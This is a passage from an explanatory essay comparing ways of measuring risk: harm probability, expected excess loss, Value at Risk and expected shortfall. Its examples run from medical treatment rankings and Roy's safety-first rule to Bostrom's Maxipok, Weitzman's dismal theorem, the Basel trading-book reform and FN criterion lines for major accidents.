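Ades and colleagues also examine three rankings based on probabilities: the chance that a treatment is the best, its average chance of beating each competitor (known as SUCRA), and the chance that its advantage exceeds some threshold. The top treatments under SUCRA matched the recommendations based on averages in all ten analyses, compared with six for the chance of being best and five for the chance of exceeding a threshold.

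They then defined a ranking as valid under uncertainty if it puts the treatment with the higher average first when uncertainty is equal, and the more certain treatment first when averages are equal. They tested rankings on 25 imaginary treatments with averages from 1.1 to 1.5 and standard deviations from 1 to 5, all following bell curves. Only the rankings by loss-adjusted expected value and by the chance of exceeding 0.6 passed.

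The second success occurs because 0.6 is below all the averages. When the threshold is above a treatment's average, a wider bell curve makes the treatment more likely to exceed it, so uncertainty raises its rank. Ades and colleagues conclude that the chance of exceeding a threshold is unsuitable for routine use, because the threshold would have to be below every treatment's average.

That objection is weaker when the threshold is zero. A panel that wants to improve on the reference won't consider treatments with negative averages, and this ranking always passes the test among the rest. The average minus a harm penalty with the same benchmark also passes among those treatments. A penalty on the standard deviation passes whatever the averages are. The test therefore doesn't single out a penalty based on expected loss.

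Loss adjustment can also fail the test when outcomes don't follow a bell curve. Options A and C from the start of this discussion have the same mean, but C has a larger standard deviation because of its small chance of a very large gain, so the test requires A to rank higher. Loss adjustment ranks C higher, at 7.8 to A's 7.6, because only A can lose anything. This is a fault in the test rather than the ranking, at least if uncertainty means standard deviation, as it does in their grid. The fault matters less for large trials, where uncertainty about an average effect is usually close to a bell curve.

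Another of their examples is a better argument against ranking by probability. Treatment A's advantage over the reference is almost exactly 1. Treatment B's is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and treatment C's is 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of beating the reference is nearly 100% for A and 97.7% for the other two, so ranking by that chance puts A first and ties B with C. Loss adjustment ranks C first, with 2.99, then B with 1.99 and A with 1.00.

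This is a good reason not to rank treatments by probability alone. It is a weak objection to a harm charge, which starts from the average. With a benchmark of zero, a harm charge also ranks C above B, and it ranks A above C only if b is more than about 88, which is very large when the advantages are between 1 and 3.

Ades and colleagues consider a further requirement essential, that a ranking must reflect the size of a loss and not just its probability, but this assumes the answer to the question of which measure to use. They also object to rules with arbitrary settings, but subtracting the expected loss exactly once is a setting too. They justify it with decision theory, where the expected loss equals the value of perfect information, meaning the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. That is what the information is worth to someone who could buy it, but it isn't a reason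 for a panel that has to decide now to subtract the expected loss once instead of twice or not at all.

They acknowledge that the method may not suit life-threatening conditions, since there is evidence that people in very poor health prefer to take risks. For those patients, a positive loss weight could rule out a risky treatment they want.

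## The case for limiting the chance of harm

Ignoring the size of a loss can be reasonable when size makes no difference to the person deciding or when nobody can estimate it. It can also be easier to check how often harm occurred than how much damage it did.

### When every disaster is equally bad

Under Roy's safety-first rule (1952), an investor names a disaster level and picks the portfolio with the smallest chance of ending at or below it. *Comment* (2009), a journal note, describes the rule's objective as economic survival and contrasts it with Markowitz's objective of maximising expected utility.

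An investor can apply the rule without knowing the full distribution of returns. If a portfolio has mean m, above d, and standard deviation s, Chebyshev's inequality gives a ceiling on the chance of disaster:

P(X ≤ d) ≤ s²/(m − d)²

The portfolio with the highest (m − d)/s has the lowest ceiling on the chance of disaster. If returns follow a bell curve, it also has the lowest actual chance.

Suppose a cautious fund has a mean return of 4% and a standard deviation of 8%, and a bold fund has a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%. If losing 20% would bankrupt the investor, the mean return is 3 standard deviations above that threshold for the cautious fund and 1.4 for the bold one. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of bankruptcy is about 0.1% with the cautious fund and 8% with the bold one. If the investor instead needs to earn 3% to repay a debt, the means are 0.125 and 0.25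 standard deviations above the threshold, so the bold fund is safer, with a 40% chance of failure against 45% for the cautious fund.

Roy's rule makes sense only if there is a real threshold, such as bankruptcy or starvation, and everything beyond it is equally bad. The second condition is often true for the person deciding but false for everyone else. Suppose a company's owner has 10 invested in it and isn't liable for its debts. If the company loses 12, the owner loses 10 and the creditors lose 2. If it loses 1,000, the owner still loses 10 but the creditors lose 990. The owner has no selfish reason to care how far the loss exceeds 10, so the creditors shouldn't let the owner choose the measure of risk.

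If all outcomes below the line really are equally bad for everyone, an analyst should give them all the same score. Every harm then has the same size, and the two measures agree. So the argument shows that money is sometimes a poor measure of loss, not that the size of a loss is irrelevant.

Roy's rule also disregards differences between outcomes above the line. It ranks an option with a 1.9% chance of ruin above one with a 2% chance, whatever the difference in average return. A harm charge or a chance constraint can use the same line and still take average return into account.

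### An acceptable outcome for humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a similar rule for humanity in a 2013 paper on existential risk. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future.

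The rule ignores how good an OK future would be. This does no harm if every possible future has either value H or almost no value. If p is the probability of a future with value H, the expected value is pH and the expected excess loss measured from H is (1 − p)H. Raising p raises the first and lowers the second, so also considering the size of the loss would not change the choice. Bostrom himself stated this condition, writing that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

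Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls the condition Dichotomy and rejects it. In its main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

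Forethought divides the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 marks the action and 0 marks doing nothing special. The government's effect on P changes expected value by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and its effect on K changes it by 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the government lowers expected value by 0.04. Maxipok counts only the effect on P. A harm charge would count both effects and would favour the government only if b were above 4, which means penalising extinction by more than four times the value of the whole future, on top of the loss of that future.

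Forethought considers three reasons for believing in Dichotomy. The first is that any sufficiently good civilisation will eventually reach a near-ideal state. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what is morally valuable and not care. The second is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But bad futures could still differ enormously, because there is no plausible limit on how bad things can get. The third is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that all other futures are nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this, but points out that different groups might divide the resources of space between them. The total value could then be anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much went to the groups that used them best.

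Another defence, which doesn't need Dichotomy, is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Forethought replies that institutions enforced by advanced AI, or the first division of space between rival groups, might last just as long.

The possibility of very bad futures seems the most serious problem for a rule that ignores the size of harm. Suppose humanity is certain to end up in a future full of suffering, and a policy would make that future ten times as large. The probability of an OK outcome is zero with or without the policy, so Maxipok gives no reason to reject it.

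A commenter in *Against Maxipok*, an online discussion of the paper, replies that Maxipok can be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false. This is a fair point, and closer to what Bostrom's own condition allows. The heuristic works best for choices that mainly affect the risk of extinction and don't require comparing one catastrophe with another. It works badly for choices like the world government example, which reduce that risk by making the future worse if humanity survives.

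### A loss with no reliable average

Another reason to ignore size is that the data may not reveal it. Suppose losses L follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for catastrophes, in which

P(L > u) = u^(−a) for u ≥ 1

The tail exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower a means a heavier tail. With a benchmark loss of u, the harm probability is u^(−a). The expected excess loss is the area under the same curve beyond u:

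∫ s^(−a) ds, for s from u to infinity, = u^(1 − a)/(a − 1) if a > 1

If a is 1 or less, the area is infinite. The table uses a benchmark of 10. Its last two columns assume that no loss can exceed a cap, so the integral stops at the cap.

| Tail exponent a | Harm probability | Expected excess loss, no cap | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
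| 1.1 | 0.079 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | infinite | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | infinite | 7.4 | 27.2 |

Lowering a from 1.5 to 1.1 multiplies the harm probability by 2.5 and the expected excess loss by more than 12. An analyst could easily make an error of that size. With 100 recorded losses and an estimate of 1.3, the usual 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 1.05 to 1.55. Over that range, the harm probability varies from 0.03 to 0.09 and the expected excess loss from 0.5 to 18.

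A cap makes every figure finite, but when the tail is heavy, the result depends on the cap. If a is 0.9, raising the cap from 1,000 to 1 million nearly quadruples the expected excess loss but doesn't change the probability of harm.

This argument strongly supports measuring the chance of harm but only weakly supports the harm charge, because the charge is subtracted from the mean, which includes the same unreliable losses. The average loss in this model is a/(a − 1), which rises from 3 to 11 as a falls from 1.5 to 1.1 and is infinite at 1. A decision-maker can avoid this problem only by leaving average losses out of the rule, for example by minimising the cost of precautions subject to a chance constraint or by using Roy's rule.

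### How often the average is infinite

Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, point out that Roy's rule and Value at Risk still work when the average loss is infinite, but expected shortfall does not. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) adds that an infinite expected shortfall is hard to interpret as an amount of capital to hold in reserve.

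Such heavy tails seem to be uncommon in stock returns. Several of the studies that Ibragimov and Walden cite estimate a tail exponent between 2 and 5, though one reports a range that starts at 0.9. Exponents below 1 appear in some data on operational losses and on the financial returns from technological innovations. So the argument is stronger for a bank managing the risk of fraud or failed systems than for someone who owns an index fund.

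When the average is infinite, limiting the probability of harm can mean avoiding diversification, which looks wrong because diversification normally makes an investor safer. Ibragimov and Walden describe a class of heavy-tailed risks for which diversification makes every level of disaster more likely. The average of n independent risks of this kind, all with exponent a, behaves like a single risk multiplied by n^(1/a − 1). If a is 0.5, the multiplier is n, so splitting money equally between ten such risks is like holding one of them with all its gains and losses ten times as large. The tail is so heavy that adding risks brings in extreme losses faster than averaging shrinks them.

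The advice against diversifying doesn't result from penalising the chance of harm. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves that, for a related class of losses, diversification is worse under every well-defined attitude to risk that ranks smaller losses above larger ones.

Real losses are capped, since nobody can lose more than everything. Ibragimov and Walden show that diversifying can still make disaster more likely if the cap is high enough relative to the number of risks. But the cap makes expected excess loss finite, and spreading money among identical risks never raises it, because the excess loss of an average is at most the average of the excess losses. Roy's rule therefore favours putting everything into one risk, while a limit on expected loss favours spreading it. Someone who would be ruined on reaching the disaster threshold might reasonably follow Roy,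 but for anyone else the cap removes the main reason for ignoring the size of losses.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophic climate change has no reliable average cost either. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on the average marginal utility of future consumption, which is the value of an extra unit averaged across possible futures, weighted by their probability. An extra unit is worth most in the futures where people are poorest.

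Set today's consumption at 1 and let future consumption be C. With a common utility function, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1%. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" then follows in three steps:

1. Let y be the logarithm of C, and suppose it follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation. Terrible futures become improbable faster than an extra unit becomes valuable, so the average is finite.
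2. In practice, people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.
3. The value of an extra unit is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

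No finite amount of extra data helps. Weitzman proves the result for other distributions too, provided that prior beliefs about the spread don't make very large values too improbable.

The obvious reply is to cap losses, and Weitzman does so himself. He sets a floor under consumption based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if avoiding catastrophe is worth 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. A one-in-10,000 chance of hitting the floor then adds about 1 to the average in the first case and about 100 in the second. The cap removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on a number nobody knows. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity a "side show" and says the real problem is this lack of robustness.

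Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the utility function because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also shows that a heavy tail isn't enough to make expected utility infinite. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and expected utility is finite whenever k + 2 exceeds η. For example, it is finite when k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but not when k = 1 and η = 3.5.

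Other critics argue that the theorem concerns only the first unit of consumption set aside for the future. Once people have moved some consumption into the future for certain, future consumption can't fall to zero, so the value of moving more is finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that no climate policy can guarantee such a transfer. Of the criticisms Millner reviews, only the one about the utility function holds up. But accepting it means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole, and Millner shows that social welfare can lack a lower limit even if every individual's utility has one.

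The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider. A chance constraint doesn't require anyone to price a catastrophe, so it might seem to avoid their dispute. Weitzman doesn't propose one, but his figures can be used to test whether it would. He compares two distributions for eventual global warming, a Pareto distribution and a bell curve. Both give a 50% chance that doubling carbon dioxide causes at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance that it causes at least 4.5°C.

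| Greenhouse gases (parts per million) | At least 5°C, Pareto | At least 5°C, bell curve | At least 10°C, Pareto | At least 10°C, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.83% | practically 0 |
| 600 | 15% | 14% | 1.9% | 0.001% |
| 700 | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 800 | 38% | 42% | 4.8% | 0.64% |
| 900 | 52% | 51% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Suppose governments accept at most a 10% chance of 5°C of warming. The highest permitted concentration is then between 500 and 600 parts per million under either distribution. If they instead accept at most a 1% chance of 10°C, the limit is slightly more than 500 under the Pareto distribution and more than 800 under the bell curve.

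Limiting the chance of harm therefore solves the problem only if the benchmark is close to outcomes people have evidence about. If the benchmark is far out in the tail, the probability of reaching it is as much a guess as the size of the damage.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Both measures can mislead when there is too little data. Option B loses 100 with a 2% chance, so the probability that 100 independent trials show no loss is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. B would then appear to have a harm probability and an expected excess loss of zero. Option A, which loses 1 with a 20% chance, would almost certainly show some losses, so it would look worse on both measures. An analyst needs 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss from B.

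An analyst can put an upper limit on the probability of harm even when no harm has been observed. After 100 harmless trials, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 harmless trials. If the trials share a common cause, such as a single batch of a drug, they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

A record of this kind can't put a ceiling on expected excess loss unless the analyst knows how large a loss could be. Suppose an option also has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. That chance adds only 0.0001 percentage points to harm probability but 1,000 to expected excess loss, and the loss would almost certainly not occur in 100 trials. If the analyst knows that no loss can exceed 100, the ceiling of 3% on harm probability gives a ceiling of 3 on expected excess loss. Harm probability therefore has an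 advantage here only when the analyst can't put a believable ceiling on losses.

### Counting harms and scoring forecasts

A limit on the chance of harm is also easier to audit than a limit on its size. Suppose a contractor promises to cause harm in at most 1% of cases, and an inspector finds 20 harms in 1,000 independent cases. If the contractor had kept the promise, the chance of finding 20 or more would be at most about 0.3%. The inspector doesn't need to know how severe the harms were, although both sides have to agree on what counts as a harm.

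Checking the average size of harm takes more data than checking the chance of harm. When harms are rare and independent, an estimate of their frequency based on N harms has a relative error of about 1/√N. For expected excess loss, the relative error is √(1 + v²)/√N, where v is the standard deviation of severity divided by its average. If v is 3, the inspector needs ten times as many harms for the same precision. If severity has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2 or less, v is infinite and the formula gives no usable margin of error.

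Statisticians define what can be checked more formally. They call a measure elicitable if some scoring rule gives the correct forecast the best average score. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) describes such a measure as the solution to a problem of minimising forecast error. Without such a scoring rule, an auditor who compares two forecasters' scores might reward the worse forecaster.

The probability of harm is elicitable, meaning that forecasts can be scored so that the true probability has the lowest average penalty. For example, the penalty can be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, recorded as 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an average penalty of 0.16, while forecasts of 10% and 30% both have 0.17.

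Elicitability gives no reason to prefer harm probability to expected excess loss, because expected excess loss at a fixed benchmark is elicitable too. It is an average, so the same squared penalty works with the size of the excess loss in place of the 1 or 0, unless the tail is so heavy that the average penalty is infinite.

The difficulty arises with expected shortfall because the point where the worst cases begin is not fixed in advance. For example, one business might lose 4 for certain, while another has a 25% chance of losing 8 and otherwise loses nothing. Over the worst half of cases, expected shortfall is 4 for both, since the second business loses 8 in half of those cases and nothing in the other half.

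If a coin toss decides which business a forecaster faces, the chance of losing 8 is 12.5%, the chance of losing 4 is 50%, and the average loss in the worst half of cases is 5. A scoring rule that made 4 the best forecast for each business separately would also give 4 the best average score for the coin toss. But the correct forecast for the coin toss is 5, so no scoring rule can make the correct forecast score best in all three cases.

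Value at Risk does not have this problem. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives a scoring rule for it. For the loss exceeded 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.01 for each unit by which the forecast exceeds the actual loss and 0.99 for each unit by which it falls short. The correct forecast has the lowest average penalty.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, get round the difficulty by scoring expected shortfall and Value at Risk as a pair. They show how to use such a scoring rule to test which of two forecasting methods is better. Once a forecaster has stated where the worst cases begin, expected shortfall is the average loss beyond that point, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that an auditor can compare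 only joint forecasts this way, not forecasts of expected shortfall alone.

Expected shortfall's lack of elicitability is only a limited objection to it. Variance isn't elicitable on its own either, and analysts have used it for decades. Fissler and colleagues also distinguish comparing forecasters from the traditional audit, which tests whether one set of estimates is correct and doesn't need elicitability. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* cites work by Acerbi and Székely on a separate standard of "backtestability", which expected shortfall meets.

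The better argument from auditing is the practical one that harms can be easier to count than to measure. It is strongest when an inspector can recognise a harm at once but would need years to establish its severity, as with a workplace injury that may become a permanent disability. A count is also easy to explain to the public, since people tend to judge risk by the chance of loss. But relying on the count alone is safe only if the people under inspection can't improve it by allowing fewer, larger harms, as the investor who left the worst states uninsured did.

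## Rules for banks and for major accidents

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, bank regulators moved from limiting the chance of a loss towards limiting its size. Safety regulators also have to choose between these approaches for explosions and toxic leaks. Several set a separate limit on the chance of an accident for every possible number of deaths.

### Why the Basel Committee changed its measure

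A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of supervisors from more than two dozen countries and territories, agrees on minimum capital standards, which each member writes into its own rules. From 1996, banks with approved models based the capital for their trading on 99% Value at Risk, the loss they had a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days.

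That capital proved too small in the crisis. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that Value at Risk could not capture "tail risk" and had given banks an incentive to take it on. The review proposed replacing Value at Risk with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases.

A simple contract shows the incentive. It earns 10 with a 99.2% chance and loses 1,000 with a 0.8% chance. The loss is too rare to affect the 99% Value at Risk, so a bank that held only this contract would need no capital, and it could hold a hundred of them on the same terms. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of 0.8% with the loss and 1.7% with the gain, so the 97.5% expected shortfall is

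(0.8 × 1,000 − 1.7 × 10)/2.5 = 313

and it grows in proportion to the number of contracts. Basak and Shapiro's investor, who left the worst states uninsured, exploited the same gap.

Expected shortfall also has a gap, though a smaller one. If the contract instead has a 0.008% chance of losing 100,000, its expected shortfall is about 310, nearly the same as before. Capital of that size would cover almost a third of the original loss but only 0.3% of the new one. Within the worst 2.5% of cases, expected shortfall, like the loss weight, is neutral between rare disasters and more common losses.

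The Committee also lowered the percentage from 99% to 97.5%. For losses that follow a bell curve, this makes the two measures almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The change matters when large losses are more common than a bell curve implies. The table uses the Pareto distribution from the previous section, where a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

| Distribution of losses | 99% Value at Risk | 97.5% expected shortfall | Increase |
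|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Pareto, exponent 5 | 2.51 | 2.61 | 4% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 4.64 | 5.13 | 11% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 26% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 21.5 | 35.1 | 63% |

Most of the studies of stock returns mentioned earlier put the exponent between 2 and 5, so for an ordinary portfolio of shares the new measure alone might add between 4% and 26%. Other parts of the reform can easily add more. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the standard on banks' own models, requires a bank to calculate expected shortfall as if its markets were going through their worst 12 months in a period reaching back at least to 2007. The bank must also allow for the time it would take to get out of a position, which is ten days for the share prices of large companies but 60 for the credit spreads of risky corporate borrowers.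 A bank exposed only to those spreads has to multiply its ten-day figure by √6, or about 2.4. A rise in a bank's capital after the reform is therefore poor evidence of how much the choice of measure matters.

### Building expected shortfall from expected excess loss

Let L be the loss, so that a gain is a negative L. The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that 97.5% expected shortfall is the lowest value that the following expression can take for any number c:

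c + 40 × E[max(L − c, 0)]

The second term contains an expected excess loss, with c as the benchmark, and the 40 is 1/0.025.

The variable c can be read as an amount of capital. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes about 40 × P(L > c) off the second, because each unit of loss beyond the capital counts 40 times. The total therefore falls as long as the chance of a loss above c is more than 2.5%, so the best c is the 97.5% Value at Risk. At that point, expected excess loss equals 2.5% times the average excess in the worst 2.5% of cases. Multiplying by 40 leaves the average excess, and adding c gives the average loss in those cases, which is expected shortfall.

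So expected shortfall weights expected excess loss heavily and uses a benchmark that changes with the portfolio. The changing benchmark distinguishes it from the loss-weight rule and matters a good deal when a bank combines two risks.

### Pooling two bonds

Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of defaulting and losing 100, and otherwise loses nothing. A bank can buy two units of this bond, or one unit and one of another bond that has the same odds and defaults independently. The chance that at least one of the two bonds defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, and the chance that both do is 0.04² = 0.16%.

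| | Two units of one bond | One unit each of two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Expected loss | 8 | 8 |
| Expected loss beyond 100 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 95% Value at Risk | 0 | 100 |
| 99% Value at Risk | 200 | 100 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 200 | 106.4 |

Diversification looks dangerous when risk is measured by the chance of a loss, because two bonds give the bank two chances to lose something. Expected loss is the same either way. So with a benchmark of zero, neither of the two basic measures is lower when the bank spreads its money. Expected excess loss is lower once the benchmark lies between zero and the largest loss. For example, the expected loss in excess of 100 is 25 times as large for the concentrated holding.

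The result for Value at Risk depends on the percentage. At 95%, each bond on its own needs no capital, since a 4% chance of loss is within the permitted 5%, but the two together need 100. A bank could avoid the requirement by moving each bond into a separate subsidiary. At 99%, the diversified holding needs less capital than the concentrated one. Combining two bonds can still raise the requirement at 99%, but only if each has a chance of default between about 0.5% and 1%.

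In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath turned complaints of this kind into a definition. They called a measure of risk "coherent" if it meets four conditions:

1. A portfolio that never loses more than another has no more risk.
2. Adding one unit of cash to a portfolio lowers its risk by one unit.
3. Doubling a portfolio doubles its risk.
4. The risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

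Value at Risk meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, as in the bond example at 95%. Expected excess loss with a fixed benchmark can fail both the third and the fourth. With the benchmark at a loss of 100, one unit of the bond has an expected excess loss of zero, but two units have an expected excess loss of 4.

Expected shortfall meets all four, and the formula above gives a short proof of the fourth. Let c₁ and c₂ be the best values of c for two portfolios with losses L₁ and L₂. The sum c₁ + c₂ may not be the best value for the combined portfolio, but it is a permitted one, so the combined expected shortfall is at most

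c₁ + c₂ + 40 × E[max(L₁ + L₂ − c₁ − c₂, 0)]

The excess loss of the combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the two separate excess losses, because a surplus in one portfolio can only offset a shortage in the other. The expression is therefore at most the sum of the two expected shortfalls.

It is less obvious that a regulator should insist on every condition. A holding ten times as large may be more than ten times as hard to sell in a crisis, but the third condition doesn't allow for this. The Basel waiting times don't address it, because they depend on the type of risk, not on how much of it the bank holds.

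One objection to the fourth condition follows Roy's safety-first reasoning. A bank with no capital fails after any loss, so the concentrated holding is safer if all failures are equally bad. This objection is strongest for banks without capital, which capital rules exist to prevent. Once the bank has capital of 100, it has a 4% chance of failing if it holds two units of one bond and a 0.16% chance if it holds one unit of each.

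The Basel standard gives banks only part of the credit for diversification that expected shortfall would allow. It averages the expected shortfall of the whole portfolio with the sum of the separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If a bank's expected shortfall is 60 for interest rates, 80 for shares and 100 for the two together, the standard uses 120, the average of 100 and 140. The supervisors had observed in 2013 that the benefits of diversification can disappear in times of stress.

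### Where banks still count losses

Supervisors still use Value at Risk to check whether a bank's model works. They count the days on which the bank lost more than the 99% Value at Risk that the model predicted. The Basel Committee sets capital for most modelled risks at 1.5 times the model's figure, and too many such days can raise the multiplier to 2, which increases the capital by a third.

A correct model will produce about 2.5 such days in a year of 250 trading days. Counting them is simpler than scoring forecasts of expected shortfall on their own, which is harder for the reasons given in the discussion of elicitability. But each day counts once, whether the loss was slightly above the prediction or ten times as large. A model that gets the frequency right can therefore pass the supervisor's test even if it badly underestimates the largest losses, which are the reason for using expected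 shortfall.

The standard also keeps Value at Risk for the danger that a borrower defaults, using the loss that a bank has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. If a bank lends to one company with a 0.06% yearly chance of default, the loan's 99.9% Value at Risk is zero, whatever its size. If the bank splits the money between two such companies that default independently, the chance of a loss is about 0.12%, and the Value at Risk rises to half the amount lent (assuming that the bank recovers nothing from a default). The pooling anomaly therefore remains in the reformed rules. Real banks hold hundreds of bonds, which makes the anomaly less stark, and the standard requires models to reflect concentrations. Even so, a 99.9% threshold handles a very large loan to one very safe borrower badly.

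The Committee concedes that nobody can directly backtest this figure. The chance of harm is easy to audit only when there are enough cases to count, and a correct model would produce, on average, one exception in a thousand years.

### Adoption in late 2026

The Basel Committee settled on expected shortfall in January 2016. By early December 2026, none of the three largest Western banking jurisdictions had put it into effect for capital requirements based on banks' own trading models.

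American regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace their measure based on Value at Risk with one based on expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the central bank should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

The European Union's rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, after earlier postponements. The European Commission expected other major jurisdictions to be even later and wanted to protect EU banks from a disadvantage (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements*, 2026). In June it therefore adopted three years of relief. This includes a multiplier that a bank can use to cancel out an increase in its capital requirement (MLex, *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward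 by EU Commission*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states had three months to object, which could be extended by another three.

Britain plans to introduce most of the reform's new standards on 1 January 2027 and those for internal models of market risk on 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury, the finance ministry. A&O Shearman explains in *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* that banks may keep their existing models until then.

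Even when all these rules are in force, few banks may calculate expected shortfall for most of their trading. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that the EU's relief had done little by October to encourage the use of internal models. A month later, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that a further reform, inspired by the American one, would probably increase their use only slightly. (FRTB is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the Basel Committee's name for the reform, and IMA is the internal models approach.) Banks without approved models use a standardised method with charges that regulators set. The Committee used 97.5% expected shortfall to choose those charges, so the measure still affects these banks, but a common set of charges may not capture the tail of a particular bank's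 portfolio well.

### Limits for accidents of every size

A safety regulator can start by limiting the danger to each person who lives near a hazardous site. According to *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a TU Delft online textbook, an extra one-in-a-million chance of death every year shortens life expectancy by about a day, and an extra one-in-a-thousand chance shortens it by more than three years. One person either dies or doesn't, so ranking risks by the chance of harm or by the size of harm gives the same order.

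However, limits on individual risk don't prevent disasters. As in the earlier example of a contaminated batch, each person's risk can be the same whether the deaths would come one at a time from unrelated leaks or all at once in a single explosion.

To tell the two cases apart, engineers draw an FN curve. For every number N, it gives F(N), the expected yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can then set a criterion line and require the curve to stay on or below it everywhere:

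F(N) ≤ k/Nᵃ

Here k sets how strict the line is, and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls. The line is straight on a chart with logarithmic scales.

In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive called an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Taken literally, this is a chance constraint, because it treats accidents with 50 deaths and 5,000 deaths the same. Analysts often extend this single point to other numbers of deaths by drawing a line through it with an exponent of 1, which limits the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths to 0.01/N. The long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous sites sets the limit at 0.001/N², starting at ten deaths.

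| Deaths | British line (0.01/N) | Dutch line (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years |

The Dutch line is 100 times as strict as the British line at ten deaths and 10,000 times as strict at 1,000. The two lines are used differently, though. The British line marks the top of a middle band. According to the consultancy Risktec, an operator in that band must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are impracticable or their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Dutch line has served as a guide value that authorities could exceed if they justified it.

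People often describe the exponent as a measure of risk aversion. For a site that can have only one size of accident, with N deaths and a yearly frequency f, the criterion becomes

f × Nᵃ ≤ k

An exponent of 0 limits the frequency of accidents of any size, an exponent of 1 limits expected deaths, and an exponent of 2 limits the average of the squared number of deaths. These are the partial moments of orders 0, 1 and 2, with zero deaths as the benchmark. Høj makes this point in *F-N Criterion lines* for an exponent of 1, where frequency times deaths is the same for a single event at any point on the line.

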